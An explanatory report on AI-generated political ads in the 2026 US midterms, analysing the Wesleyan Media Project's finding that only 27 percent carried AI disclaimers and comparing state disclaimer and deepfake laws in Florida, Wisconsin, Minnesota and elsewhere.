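# Missing AI disclaimers on political ads in the 2026 US midterms and the state laws that governed them

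## Political ads, disclaimers and generative AI

Political ads in the United States carry a notice, usually called a disclaimer, naming who paid for them. Since 2019, a growing number of states have written rules about a second notice, disclosing when generative AI produced some or all of an ad's images, video or sound. Most of the AI ads that researchers found before the November 2026 midterm elections lacked this second notice. By mid-October, only 27 percent of the 220 ads on a list kept by the Wesleyan Media Project (WMP), a university group that tracks political advertising, had one (Greenwood, 2026, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*).

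The sponsor disclaimer, the older kind of notice, is the "paid for by" line. In federal races, its contents are set by the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that administers campaign finance law. The FEC's *Advertising and disclaimers* gives sample wordings, such as "Paid for by the Sam Jones for Congress Committee" for a candidate's own ad. An outside group must give its full name, its street address, telephone number or website, and a statement that no candidate authorized the ad. On television, the written line must stay on screen for at least four seconds and fill at least four percent of the picture's height. A candidate who pays for a television ad must also approve it aloud, on camera or in a voiceover. The regulation, published in the eCFR as *Communications; advertising; disclaimers*, also covers anyone else whose public advertising urges a vote for or against a candidate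 or asks for contributions. The required line doesn't depend on how the ad was made, so it is the same whether the sponsor hires an actor, licenses old footage or generates a face with software.

An AI disclaimer is a written or spoken notice inside an ad that its makers used AI to create or alter it. It can be as short as the words "AI-generated" in a corner of the screen. An ad can have this notice without the one saying who paid for it, or the reverse. The R Street Institute, a think tank, calls AI disclosure a familiar concept, since the FEC and many states already require campaigns to disclose other things. AI use is harder to establish than who paid, though, because payment leaves records, while whether an ad counts as made with AI is a matter of degree, and often only its makers know how they used it.

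Labels that online platforms attach are separate from disclaimers within a video. During the 2026 Texas primaries, a parody channel published an AI video of politicians as babies, and YouTube displayed its own "Altered or synthetic content" label with it, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Because that label is not part of the video, someone who sees the clip elsewhere may never see it.

### What campaigns make with AI

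In its milder uses, AI replaces material a campaign would otherwise have bought or filmed, or repairs real material. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives the example of an AI-generated handshake used in place of stock footage. Jesse Jackson Jr., who was running for his old House seat in Illinois, released an endorsement by former Representative Bobby Rush, whose voice was enhanced with AI because cancer had weakened his vocal cords. The reporter Tiffany Hsu described that ad to Glueck in *The age of artificial intelligence political ads is upon us*.

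Other ads use AI to make their own candidate look better. The examples in Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) include Andrew Cuomo working as a subway conductor, a stockbroker, a stagehand and a window washer in the 2025 New York mayoral race, and an ad in which Jasmine Crockett, a Democrat running for the Senate in Texas, used AI to make a crowd look bigger. Few viewers would believe that Cuomo washes windows, but the crowd is more likely to mislead them because crowd size is evidence of a candidate's support.

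Other ads were more like cartoons. Ads supporting Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, showed an elephant with Donald Trump's hair and a MAGA cap. An ad from Harry Dunn, a Maryland Democrat, showed men in suits marked "Crypto" and "AIPAC" throwing golden basketballs at a carnival game. Burt Jones, a candidate for governor of Georgia, ran an ad made entirely with AI in which his opponent, Rick Jackson, inflates a hot air balloon with his own breath. The image of Jackson may be lifelike, but the act is impossible, so the ad is closer to a newspaper caricature than to a forged news clip.

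Scenes that put an opponent in unwelcome company are harder to classify as obviously fake or believable. Massie's opponents showed him dining, holding hands and checking into a hotel with two Democratic congresswomen, Ilhan Omar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Ken Paxton's primary campaign in Texas showed Senator John Cornyn, a fellow Republican, dancing with Crockett. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) counts the dance among the more obviously fake videos. Dining and checking into a hotel are ordinary activities, though, so a viewer who knew little about Massie would have fewer clues that those scenes were fake.

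The convincing cases are usually called deepfakes, meaning realistic fabricated videos, images or audio recordings that show a real person doing or saying something they did not. Definitions vary. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019* requires only that AI be used to realistically portray something that did not occur. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that campaigns for regulation, adds in its *Tracker* that an election deepfake is meant to damage a candidate's reputation and deceive voters. A lifelike video meant as satire therefore fits Ballotpedia's definition but arguably not Public Citizen's.

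Deepfakes of an opponent speaking differ in how much of the speech is invented:

- In March 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), the party's Senate campaign arm, showed James Talarico, the Democratic nominee in Texas, reciting social media posts to the camera. He had written the posts. He had never recited them.
- A county Republican committee in Virginia took real footage of Governor Abigail Spanberger and cut in AI video of her appearing to promise "commie socialist Marxism."
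- Representative Mike Collins of Georgia, a Republican who hoped to challenge Senator Jon Ossoff, had a fabricated Ossoff remark of farms, "I've only seen a farm on Instagram."

The Virginia method may be the hardest for viewers to judge, because the genuine footage makes the insertions more believable. Not all of these videos were paid ads. Cornyn posted a video depicting another rival, Representative Wesley Hunt, as a "show dog" on social media, where a campaign can reach voters without buying time or space.

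### Why campaigns took it up

In *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026), Adrian Shelley, Public Citizen's Texas director, says that falsehoods like these used to require "a full movie studio" and that few candidates would have gone to such trouble. AI tools removed most of the expense. Strategists who spoke to Reuters called AI video quick to make and cheap enough for local committees and candidates far down the ballot. Hsu gives the example of a school board race near Columbus, Ohio, in which three candidates put out AI clips of their three opponents saying outrageous things, and lost. Speed matters as much as money in a campaign, because the election calendar sets the deadlines and a response to an attack is worth little a week later.

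Political consultants, who make the ads, were already using AI for other work. Their trade body, the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC), surveyed 213 members for its report *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026). In March 2026, 57 percent used AI daily for work, up from 34 percent a year earlier, and 83 percent used it at least weekly, up from 59 percent. Most of this use never reaches voters; members valued AI chiefly for internal tasks such as drafting proposals and summarizing research. The figures therefore show how ready the industry was to put AI into ads, but don't measure how often it did.

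Usable AI tools existed in 2024, so cost and habit alone do not explain the timing. Fear of a backlash seems to have held campaigns back. In Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025), Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group, said campaign staff had expected voters to punish candidates who made deepfakes. Harper, who co-wrote a study of the 2024 election, said that belief was crumbling and pointed to the AI videos that Trump and the White House were posting. This explanation fits the gap between the parties. Among consultants, 64 percent of Republicans used AI daily, compared with 49 percent of Democrats. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reported in April that the Democratic National Committee had barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude, though not Google's Gemini, and that the party had kept AI out of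 its ads with few exceptions.

### Who can regulate a political ad

State legislatures write most of the rules on AI in political ads, and state election offices may enforce them. OPB (2026) reported that Oregon's Secretary of State investigated whether Jonathan Lockwood, a losing candidate in a Republican congressional primary, had broken a two-year-old disclosure law with videos he posted online. Congress could set a national rule but had not done so, although the *AI Ads Act* (2026), a Senate bill from July 2026, would extend an existing ban on fraudulently posing as a campaign to cover AI content. The FEC handles sponsor disclaimers in federal races, but in the summer of 2026 it lacked the quorum it needed to revise its guidance. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees broadcasting and telephone calls, has banned AI voices in robocalls and has considered a rule for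 deepfakes in television and radio ads. Platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and YouTube set their own conditions for the political ads they accept, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

States began regulating political deepfakes in 2019, well before video generators were in general use. Texas made it a crime to create a "deep fake video" with intent to injure a candidate or influence an election and to publish it within 30 days of the vote. The law covers so short a period because, as its sponsor conceded in the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2019), the technology "likely cannot be constitutionally banned altogether." California followed in October. The California Assembly Committee on Elections and Redistricting's *AB 730* (2019) summarizes that state's law as prohibiting deceptive audio or video of a candidate unless it came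 with a disclosure of the manipulation. In a statement from the California Assembly Democrats (2019), the bill's author blamed "total inaction at the federal level" for the need to act.

Both main approaches existed from the start. Texas prohibited deepfake videos even if they were labelled, while in California a notice could make the same video lawful. Most states that legislated later chose some form of notice. In 2023 Washington required disclosure, Minnesota chose a criminal ban, and Michigan passed a package with elements of both, according to MultiState's *Deepfakes in Electoral Campaigns*. By June 2025, more than 20 states had disclosure requirements and only two, Minnesota and Texas, had outright bans for a period before an election, according to *Deepfakes in Elections* (Kuckuk, 2025), a briefing for Utah legislators.

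The number of states with laws on AI-generated election content rose fastest in 2024. Five states had them at the end of 2023, and Ballotpedia counted 21 by January 2025 and 28 by that July. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* put the number at 31 in the summer of 2026, including laws in California and Hawaii that courts had blocked. Other counts from the same months differ slightly, partly because some include every law on the subject and others only those that require a disclaimer.

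### An unlabelled ad and an unlawful one

A political ad without an AI disclaimer does not necessarily break the law, as two hypothetical ads show. In the first, a candidate for state senate talks about jobs while a woman in a suit shakes hands with a man in a hard hat. Neither person exists; the campaign generated the clip instead of licensing one. In the second, a fabricated video shows the candidate's opponent confessing, in his own face and voice, to taking a bribe. Both ads have a correct sponsor disclaimer but no AI disclaimer, so a researcher counting unlabelled ads would count both.

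Whether these ads are legal depends on where and when they run. The handshake ad is lawful without a label in any state whose rule covers only deceptive depictions of real people, though some states require a disclaimer on AI content more broadly. The confession ad seems to be what legislators had in mind, but by MultiState's count 19 states had no law against it. The Texas ban covers only the 30 days before an election, so it would not apply to the confession ad in August. It would apply in late October, even if the ad were labelled, because the ban has no exception for labelled videos.

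Viewers would probably want to be told very little about the handshake, since the people in licensed stock footage are usually strangers to the candidate too, and no one expects a notice about them. They would want to know more if the man in the hard hat were a recognizable union leader, because the clip would then imply an endorsement. Viewers of the confession would want to know that the opponent never said it, and the words "AI-generated" do not quite convey that. The same words would be accurate on Rush's repaired voice, where the endorsement was real, and they did appear on the NRSC's ad, where Talarico had written the sentences himself. Paxton's ad with the dancing senator ended with a fuller notice, in small type, that some of its AI content "is satire that does not represent real events."

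Consultants' answers to the AAPC's questions about hypothetical ads show a similar pattern. A minimal edit, such as adding an American flag to the background, was ethical to 87 percent. Realistic audio of a candidate reading a quotation that had only appeared in print was ethical to 48 percent with disclosure and 14 percent without it. For invented voters presented as typical supporters, disclosure raised approval only from 5 percent to 21 percent. Among these consultants, at least, disclosure raised approval most for content that was accurate in substance and false only as a recording. Voters are stricter than consultants about a fabricated confession. In an AAPC Foundation poll that Greenwood reports, 95 percent of likely voters called it unacceptable to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said.

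Disclosure laws may also be wrong to single out AI. One Republican consultant complained in the AAPC survey that state laws were far too broad, since "AI dramatizations are ethically no different than actors." The policy researcher Scott Brennen also compared AI to actors but drew a different conclusion. In an interview with Jackson (2026) for NPR News, he said that if the worry is fake, deceptive content, it should not matter whether it comes from AI, Photoshop or an actor. By that standard, the handshake needs no notice, and the confession is objectionable however the campaign made it. The consultant's comparison holds for an actor whom nobody would mistake for the opponent, but not for a deepfake good enough to fool viewers. Washington's legislators came close to Brennen's position in 2023, when they required disclosure for manipulated audio and video without limiting the rule to AI.

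## What the 27 percent figure counts

The 27 percent figure is a share of the AI ads that the Wesleyan Media Project (WMP) found by searching for them. Nobody knows how many AI ads ran in total, so WMP could not draw a random sample. The share therefore depends on how WMP found the ads as well as on what advertisers did. WMP introduced the search on May 28 as "a new line of analysis," in a release mostly about spending on congressional and governors' races (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026).

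### How an ad reaches the list

Three political scientists direct WMP: Erika Franklin Fowler of Wesleyan, Michael Franz of Bowdoin College and Travis Ridout of Washington State University. Student assistants help them record what is in the ads. For spending data they rely on AdImpact, a media-tracking firm. According to the Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), published on September 4, an ad could enter the list in any of these ways:

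- The ad has an AI disclaimer, which WMP's staff search for.
- A news outlet or AdImpact has reported that the ad contains AI-made or AI-enhanced material.
- A WMP coder who watches the ad suspects AI, and the team confirms it.

In May, the coders had only just begun their review and were behind the ads on air, so most of the first 33 ads were identified through disclaimers and outside reports.

For each ad on the list, WMP records whether a disclaimer discloses the use of AI and how much AdImpact estimates the sponsor spent to run the ad. WMP counts the full amount even if AI supplied only two seconds of a 30-second ad. It sets no minimum amount of AI, so an ad qualifies whether AI was used to generate a handshake or fabricate a confession.

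The list covers ads on broadcast television, online and on connected TV, which means streaming through devices like Apple TV or smart television apps. Each distinct ad counts once, however often it runs, so an ad that aired heavily across a state for a month has the same weight in the 27 percent figure as one that a local candidate ran online for a few hundred dollars. The list includes only paid ads, so it excludes videos that campaigns post without paying to promote them.

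The figure counts each ad as either labelled or unlabelled. Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, describes an ad from Paxton's Senate campaign whose AI notice appears at the 20-second mark. That ad presumably counts as labelled, though viewers who stopped watching before then would have missed the notice.

### The counts from May to November

WMP published AI counts in May, September and October. Greenwood and Rogelberg both reported the October figures, which cover ads through October 11. Deck (2026) gives a post-election total in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, a short item crediting Poynter reporter Loreben Tuquero. The item gives no labelled share, so 27 percent remains the latest such figure in the table.

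| Published in 2026 | AI ads | Estimated spending | With an AI disclaimer | Republican sponsors | Democratic sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 28 | 33 | $19.7 million | 48% | 70% of ads | 18% of ads |
| September 4 | 164 | just under $80 million | 31% | 80% of ads, 83% of spending | 11% of ads, 14% of spending |
| October 15 | 220, in 34 states | $137 million | 27% | 81% of ads, 88% of spending | 12% of ads |
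| November 12 | not given | $187 million | not given | 90% of ads | not given |

The party columns do not add up to 100 because independents and groups advertising on issues sponsored the rest.

The 90 percent in the last row is probably a share of spending, although Deck calls it a share of ads. In October, about 42 of the 220 ads came from sponsors who were not Republican. Even if every new ad were Republican, the list would have had to grow to about 420 ads in a month for the Republican share to reach 90 percent. A 90 percent share of spending is more plausible because Republicans had already paid for 88 percent of the October total. They would reach 90 percent of $187 million by paying for about 95 percent of the $50 million spent after that.

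For the 2024 elections, WMP identified less than $50,000 in spending on AI ads. The October 2026 total is at least 2,700 times as large. Some of the increase may come from more thorough searching, since WMP described its tracking as new in 2026. But even if WMP had missed 99 percent of the AI spending in 2024, the true figure would have been under $5 million, so better tracking can't explain much of the increase.

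Ridout has given two explanations for the party gap. He told Rogelberg that Republican voters are more likely to react neutrally or favorably to AI ads, partly because Republican leaders like Trump have backed the industry's expansion. He also said that Democrats risk their reputations by using a tool they want regulated, according to Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026), which relays New York Times reporting. Talarico, Paxton's opponent, titled one ad "Made by humans, not AI." The search method may also widen the gap somewhat. Reporters write about fabricated videos of opponents more than about generated scenery, so a party that used AI mainly for scenery would appear on the list less often.

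### Two percent of ad spending

The $137 million spent on AI ads was a small part of midterm ad spending. On October 29 the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) put the total for the cycle at more than $7 billion, which makes the AI share about 2 percent. This slightly understates the share, because the AI count stopped on October 11 and the total ran through October 25. Dale Leal reported on October 24 that AdImpact's own estimate of total spending was more than $10 billion, which would put the AI share under 1.4 percent.

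Advertisers spent just over $100 million on the Ohio Senate race in the two weeks to October 11, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026), and another $111 million in the two weeks after. That four-week total was larger than all the spending WMP had found on AI ads since the cycle began.

The AI share seems to have grown. In May, WMP's $19.7 million was about 1 percent of the nearly $2 billion that advertisers had spent on congressional and governors' races. All of these percentages are minimums, because the numerator leaves out any AI that WMP didn't find.

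### The ads added after September

The labelled share fell from 31 percent in September to 27 percent in October, but the October figure still includes every ad from September. The share among the newer ads alone is much lower.

Only 51 labelled ads out of 164 round to 31 percent. Only 59 or 60 out of 220 round to 27 percent. So of the 56 ads that WMP added between the two releases, eight or nine had an AI disclaimer, a share near 15 percent. (Someone who works from the rounded percentages, without insisting on whole ads, gets a wider range of 12 to 19 percent.)

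This assumes that WMP left its earlier entries alone. If its staff had reclassified five labelled ads on the September list as unlabelled, 13 or 14 of the new ads, about 24 percent, would need disclaimers to produce the October figure. Five corrections in the other direction would lower the share to 5 or 7 percent. WMP's published descriptions of its method don't mention any such recoding, but with only 56 new ads, even a few changes would shift the share substantially.

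WMP had counted 16 labelled ads by May and 51 by September, so 35 of the 131 ads it added in between, or 27 percent, had a disclaimer. The share was 48 percent in the first batch, 27 percent in the second and about 15 percent in the third.

Campaigns may have been giving up on labels, but the list would probably show a decline in labelling even if they weren't. A labelled ad is easy to find on the day it airs, while unlabelled ads turn up gradually as coders work through a backlog and reporters write about them. When the coders started in earnest after May, they would have added mostly unlabelled ads, some of which may have been running for months. Ridout told Dale Leal that his team was adding ads "virtually every day," and 56 ads in the 37 days to October 11 fits that pace, but the date WMP added an ad is not the date it first ran.

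Geography could also have lowered the share of labeled ads, if more of the autumn's ads ran in states without a disclaimer rule. But the timing of the laws should have raised it. A rule covering the last 60 days before the November 3 election began to apply on September 4, the day of the second count. If such rules were doing much to get ads labeled, the newest batch would be unlikely to have the lowest share.

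### More money behind the unlabelled ads

In September, 69 percent of the ads had no AI disclaimer, but those ads accounted for 78 percent of the spending. Sponsors had spent about $62 million of the $80 million total on 113 unlabelled ads, an average of roughly $550,000 each. They had spent about $18 million on the 51 labelled ads, or $345,000 each, so the average for unlabelled ads was about 1.6 times as high.

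The ratio depends on AdImpact's estimates being about equally accurate for labelled and unlabelled ads. It is also a ratio of averages, which a few big purchases can pull up. If the unlabelled ads had cost the same on average as the labelled ones, their total would have been about $23 million lower. Five or six heavily promoted ads could account for that difference, in which case the typical unlabelled ad might have cost no more than the typical labelled one.

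More spending does not always mean more viewers, because outside groups tend to pay more per airing than candidates do. In Senate races in the two weeks to October 11, spending that favored Republicans was 36 percent higher than spending that favored Democrats, but Republicans had only 20 percent more spots on broadcast television. Ridout attributed the gap to Republicans' heavier dependence on outside groups. Still, the September numbers are evidence that unlabelled ads were not mostly obscure ones from campaigns too small to know the rules. On the available evidence, a viewer who saw an AI ad was probably less likely to see a disclaimer than the 31 percent figure suggests.

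### Which way the count errs

WMP calls its list an undercount in every release. The list almost certainly missed a larger share of unlabelled ads than of labelled ones, which would inflate the labelled share. A disclaimer can get an ad listed, whereas an unlabelled ad is listed only if somebody notices the AI.

In May, Franz said the team could catch obvious deepfakes, such as one from the Maine governor's race that shows Barack Obama patting a Republican candidate on the back while the candidate holds a pile of cash, but that it missed less obvious uses of AI. In October, Fowler said of some labelled ads that without the disclaimer "it would be hard to know that AI was there." Raw Story reported that many of the ads were identifiable only because they ran in states that require disclosure, so the team would have missed them if they had run elsewhere without a notice.

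Suppose WMP found every labelled ad but only half of the unlabelled ones. Its 60 labelled ads would then belong to a true total of about 380, and the labelled share would be 16 percent instead of 27. If it found only a quarter of the unlabelled ads, the share would be under 9 percent. Both detection rates are hypothetical, and nobody has measured the real one.

Some errors would instead inflate the count of unlabelled ads. A coder can miss a disclaimer in small type or mistake heavy conventional editing for AI. An ad made without AI has no reason to carry an AI disclaimer, so nearly every mistake of the second kind would add to the unlabelled count. WMP's team checks the coders' suspicions, though the September release doesn't give the criteria for confirmation. News coverage may also skew the list toward unlabelled ads, because a deceptive ad makes a better story without a label.

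The true labelled share could be above 27 percent only if these errors outweighed the unlabelled AI that nobody spotted, which seems unlikely. Video generators had become good enough that people who study political ads for a living could not always recognize their output, and coders had little reason to suspect milder uses, such as a generated street or crowd. The true share is probably lower than 27 percent, perhaps by a lot.

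### Why 73 percent unlabelled is not 73 percent unlawful

About 160 of the 220 ads had no AI disclaimer. How many of those broke a law depends on how many needed one.

Some of the AI ads ran in states that did not require a disclaimer. WMP found AI ads in 34 states, and according to Greenwood, 30 states required some form of disclaimer. Between 4 and 20 of the 34 states therefore had no such rule, depending on how much the two groups overlap.

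The content of the ads further narrows the number that could have broken a state law. According to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, the most common kind of state law requires labels on deepfakes. Raw Story reports that nearly half of the ads, or somewhat fewer than 110, showed AI versions of real politicians. Up to 60 of those may have had disclaimers. That leaves between about 50 and 110 ads that showed a politician's likeness without an AI disclaimer, or roughly a quarter to a half of the list. If every state had a rule limited to politicians' likenesses, in force all year, violations could not exceed that range. But some of the ads ran where no rule existed or before one took effect. A few states also have broader rules that could cover ads with no politician in them, so violations could exceed half of the list.

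Labelled ads can also break the law. A notice may be smaller or briefer than a state requires, and a disclaimer does not make an ad legal under an outright ban like the one in Texas. Some of the 27 percent may therefore have broken the law.

WMP's 27 percent figure is a labelling rate, the number of labelled ads divided by all AI ads. It is consistent with very different compliance rates. A compliance rate covers only the ads that the law required to have a disclaimer, and is the share of them that had a proper one. If the law required a disclaimer on 60 of the 220 ads, 45 of those had one, and sponsors voluntarily labelled another 15, then 60 ads would be labelled, or 27 percent, and compliance would be 75 percent. If the law required a disclaimer on 120 ads, 30 of those had one, and sponsors voluntarily labelled another 30, the labelling rate would still be 27 percent, but compliance would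 be 25 percent.

A single campaign can also noticeably change the labelling rate. Raw Story reports that Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, had posted at least 22 AI attack ads since April and that only a few disclosed the use of AI. If WMP's list included all of them, they would make up a tenth of it.

To calculate a compliance rate, researchers would need an entry for every ad in every state where it ran, because the same video can need a label in one state but not in another. Each entry would have to include the dates, the office being contested, whether the ad realistically showed a real person doing something that never happened, and the wording, size and duration of any notice. AdImpact's data should help with places and dates, since WMP already uses it to report spending by race in two-week periods. Classifying the content would be harder because someone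 would have to apply each state's legal definitions to each ad, and careful people would disagree about cases such as an ad showing a senator dancing with a rival from the other party.

An easier test would be to divide the ratio of labelled to unlabelled AI ads in states with a disclaimer rule by the same ratio in states without one. Both ratios would be too high, because WMP misses some unlabelled AI ads in every state. But if it misses about the same fraction in both groups of states, the errors cancel. The result would give some idea of whether AI ads are more likely to be labelled in states with a rule, but not of how many ads broke the law.

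## When a state law requires an AI disclaimer

Whether an ad needs an AI disclaimer depends on the law of the state where it runs. Each law combines tests of what the ad shows, what its makers intended or knew, when it runs, who paid for it and what medium it uses. Legislatures combined these tests differently. For example, a realistic AI clip of a popular former governor endorsing a candidate, made without the governor's consent, can need a disclaimer in Wisconsin, need none in Florida and be a crime in Minnesota.

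### Disclaimer laws and prohibition laws

A disclaimer law lets a sponsor use AI content in a political ad as long as the ad carries an AI disclaimer. Florida and Wisconsin adopted such laws in 2024. The Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2024) notes that the bill "does not prohibit or restrict the content of political speech generated by AI." Under the Wisconsin Legislature's *2023 Wisconsin Act 123* (2024), which covers ads created since March 23, 2024, a correct notice gives no protection from other civil or criminal liability, so a sponsor can still be liable for defamation over a labelled ad.

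A prohibition law makes it an offense to distribute certain deceptive deepfakes. Minnesota has a law of this kind, with no exception for labelled videos (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election*).

Some prohibition laws lift the ban for labelled ads. Mississippi makes it a crime to distribute a political deepfake within 90 days of an election without the depicted person's consent and with intent to affect the result, but MultiState's *Mississippi* (2024) notes that a disclaimer is a defense. A sponsor there faces much the same choice as a sponsor in Florida, which may be why *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* groups Mississippi with the disclaimer states.

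The same alert describes laws in Montana and Virginia that give people rights in their own likeness and voice. A candidate imitated in an AI ad could sue under these laws, much as a company can sue over a copied trademark. The laws protect the person depicted and do not depend on any disclaimer shown to viewers.

### What the ad has to show

Wisconsin has the broadest content test of the three laws. Its statute, which the Wisconsin Legislature certified as in effect on August 5, 2026, covers "synthetic media," meaning audio or video "substantially produced in whole or in part by means of generative artificial intelligence." The test applies whether the content is true or false, and whether or not it shows a real person. The generated handshake between two people who don't exist would need a notice. The definition does not include still images, so a mailer with a faked photograph of the opponent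 would not need one.

Florida's test is limited to false depictions of real people. Section 106.145, in the Florida Senate's *Campaign Financing* (2025), applies when an ad's AI material "appears to depict a real person performing an action" that never took place. It covers print and graphics as well as audio and video. It does not apply to the handshake, because neither person is real. It also seems not to apply to a generated scene of the opponent signing a bill that he did sign off camera, because the action occurred.

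Minnesota law defines a "deep fake" as a recording or image "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it depicts speech or conduct" that its subject never engaged in. This excludes cartoons and obvious fantasy, which Florida's wording does not clearly exclude.

Minnesota's definition also covers deep fakes made without AI. It applies to content that depended substantially on "technical means" rather than on another person's skill at impersonation, so it can include conventionally edited video but not a human impressionist's performance. This partly matches Scott Brennen's view that AI, Photoshop and actors deserve the same treatment. The Minnesota Secretary of State's leaflet *Minnesota Law Regulating Election-Related Deep Fakes 2024* (2024) describes deep fakes more narrowly than the statute does, as products of AI tools.

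### Intent and knowledge

Florida requires a notice only if someone created the AI content "with intent to injure a candidate or to deceive regarding a ballot issue." The Senate's elections committee added this condition to the bill in January 2024, which excluded most self-promotion. Andrew Cuomo's AI scenes of himself washing windows would have met Florida's content test, but they didn't injure anyone. The section doesn't define "injure." Anyone who pays for an attack ad wants its target to lose votes, so if losing votes is an injury, nearly every attack ad meets the intent condition.

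The former governor's fake endorsement is meant to help its makers' candidate and does not openly attack anyone, so Florida's AI law requires a disclaimer only if helping one candidate counts as injuring the other. An older Florida rule may still cover the ad, because it bars candidates from claiming a person's support without that person's written approval. Minnesota's ban covers deepfakes distributed with intent to "influence the result of an election," including flattering ones. Wisconsin's test is based on the ad's content and has no motive requirement.

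Knowledge matters most for people who pass on a video someone else made. Minnesota's crime requires that the person know the item is a deep fake or act with "reckless disregard" about whether it is. The 2023 version was stricter on distributors, also covering anyone who "reasonably should know." Wisconsin penalizes only someone who "intentionally violates" the rule. The Florida Elections Commission likewise handles only willful violations, but the Florida provision that makes a missing notice a crime does not mention willfulness.

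### When the ad runs and who pays for it

Of the three states, only Minnesota limits its entire rule to certain election periods. Its ban applies only during the 90 days before a party's nominating convention and again once absentee voting has started for a primary or general election.

Wisconsin has no window, and Florida has none for a "political advertisement," a paid message that expressly advocates electing or defeating a candidate. Express advocacy is a narrow category. The Wisconsin Ethics Commission's *What is an Attribution?* gives examples from that state's definition, such as "vote for," "elect" and "defeat." An attack ad can avoid all such phrases by describing the opponent's record without telling viewers how to vote.

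Florida covers many of those ads as "electioneering communications," but only within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of another election. The definition lists television, radio, print, mail and telephone, but not the internet. An online attack ad without express advocacy would need a notice only if it counted as an "other miscellaneous advertisement of a political nature," which the AI section doesn't define. Wisconsin avoids this gap by also covering "issue advocacy," meaning information about political or social issues distributed to influence an election.

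The laws also differ in whom they cover:

- Wisconsin's rule is for political committees. The analysis printed with Wisconsin Legislature's *Assembly Substitute Amendment 1, to Assembly Bill 664* (2024) lists those of candidates, parties, political action groups and referendum campaigns, among others. A wealthy individual who buys airtime alone is not on the list, although express advocacy costing more than $2,500 would require a sponsor disclaimer.
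- New Mexico's rule starts at a spending threshold. According to the New Mexico State Ethics Commission's *Resolution No. 2026-12* (2026), a sponsor must have spent more than $1,000 on ads during the election cycle.
- Minnesota's ban applies to anyone who distributes a deep fake or contracts to have one distributed, whether or not money changes hands.

### Satire, news and broadcasters

None of the three specimen statutes exempts satire, and Minnesota's has no exception for labelled deepfakes. But Minnesota's realism test still excludes some satire, because a label can keep a video from counting as a deepfake. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained this in a February 2026 ruling excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026). The court reasoned that an AI video of Kamala Harris was not a deepfake under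 the statute because its maker had labelled it a parody, which told viewers not to take the statements as fact. A state legislator had shared a copy of the same video without the label, and the court found that the ban arguably covered her post.

Mississippi exempts satire and parody by name, according to FindLaw's *Mississippi Code Title 97. Crimes § 97-13-47* (2025). New Mexico's regulators narrowed the state's disclaimer requirement after the legislature passed it. In July 2025 the state's attorney general advised the governor that the First Amendment does not allow the requirement to apply to satire and parody. The ethics commission responded in August 2026 by promising to enforce it only where someone had spent money to support or oppose a candidate or ballot question. That promise reassures comedians with no stake in the race, but it does not exempt a campaign that pays for a satirical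 attack. A separate rule does require the commission's director to check for protected speech before starting an assessment.

News reports are mostly exempt because of how the laws define what they cover. Florida excludes news stories and commentary from electioneering communications, and Wisconsin's rule does not cover newsrooms because they are not political committees. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* notes that most other states let broadcasters show deepfakes in genuine news coverage, often only if they add a disclaimer when they suspect AI was used.

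States differ on whether a station is liable for the ads it is paid to run. Wisconsin exempts broadcasters and other carriers from liability for ads that aren't their own. Florida's law has nearly the same effect because it penalizes only the people whom the sponsor disclaimer must identify as paying for, sponsoring or approving the ad. Minnesota exempts stations only for candidate ads that federal law requires them to air. That exemption doesn't cover a station that sells time for an outside group's deepfake, though a prosecutor would still have to prove what the station knew and intended.

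### The notice and the penalty

Florida and Wisconsin both prescribe the wording of the disclaimer, so a tag reading "AI-generated" in the corner of the screen satisfies neither law. Florida requires the sentence "Created in whole or in part with the use of generative artificial intelligence (AI)." In a video, it must be readable throughout and fill at least 4 percent of the picture's height, or about 43 pixels on a standard high-definition screen. The FEC's written sponsor line has the same minimum height but only has to appear for four seconds. For audio, Florida requires a spoken disclaimer of at least three seconds at the start or end.

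Wisconsin requires the disclaimer to appear for as long as each AI-generated portion lasts. It must read "This video content generated by AI" for video, "This audio content generated by AI" for audio, or "This content generated by AI" for both. A radio ad must include "Contains content generated by AI" at the beginning and end.

The AI notice that appeared 20 seconds into one of Paxton's ads would have come too late under Florida's rule, but soon enough under Wisconsin's if the AI content began at the same moment. Colorado and Washington require a label on screen and another in the file's metadata, the descriptive information that software stores with a video and viewers don't see.

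Wisconsin's statute requires the notice to be "readable, legible, and readily accessible" but sets no letter size. The state's ethics commission presumes that a sponsor disclaimer meets the same standard if, among other things, it stays visible for at least four seconds. A notice shown only during a two-second AI clip would be too short to qualify for that presumption. That would not prove a violation, and a cautious sponsor can leave the notice up longer.

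The penalties are far apart:

| State | Penalty | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | First-degree misdemeanor, plus civil fines of up to $2,500 per count | Anyone can file a complaint with the elections commission, which must offer a fast hearing |
| Wisconsin | Civil forfeiture of up to $1,000 per intentional violation | State authorities, under the campaign finance law's general enforcement rules |
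| Minnesota | Usually up to 90 days in jail and a $1,000 fine; up to five years and $10,000 for a repeat offense within five years | Prosecutors; the attorney general, local government attorneys, the person depicted or an injured candidate can also ask a court to stop distribution |

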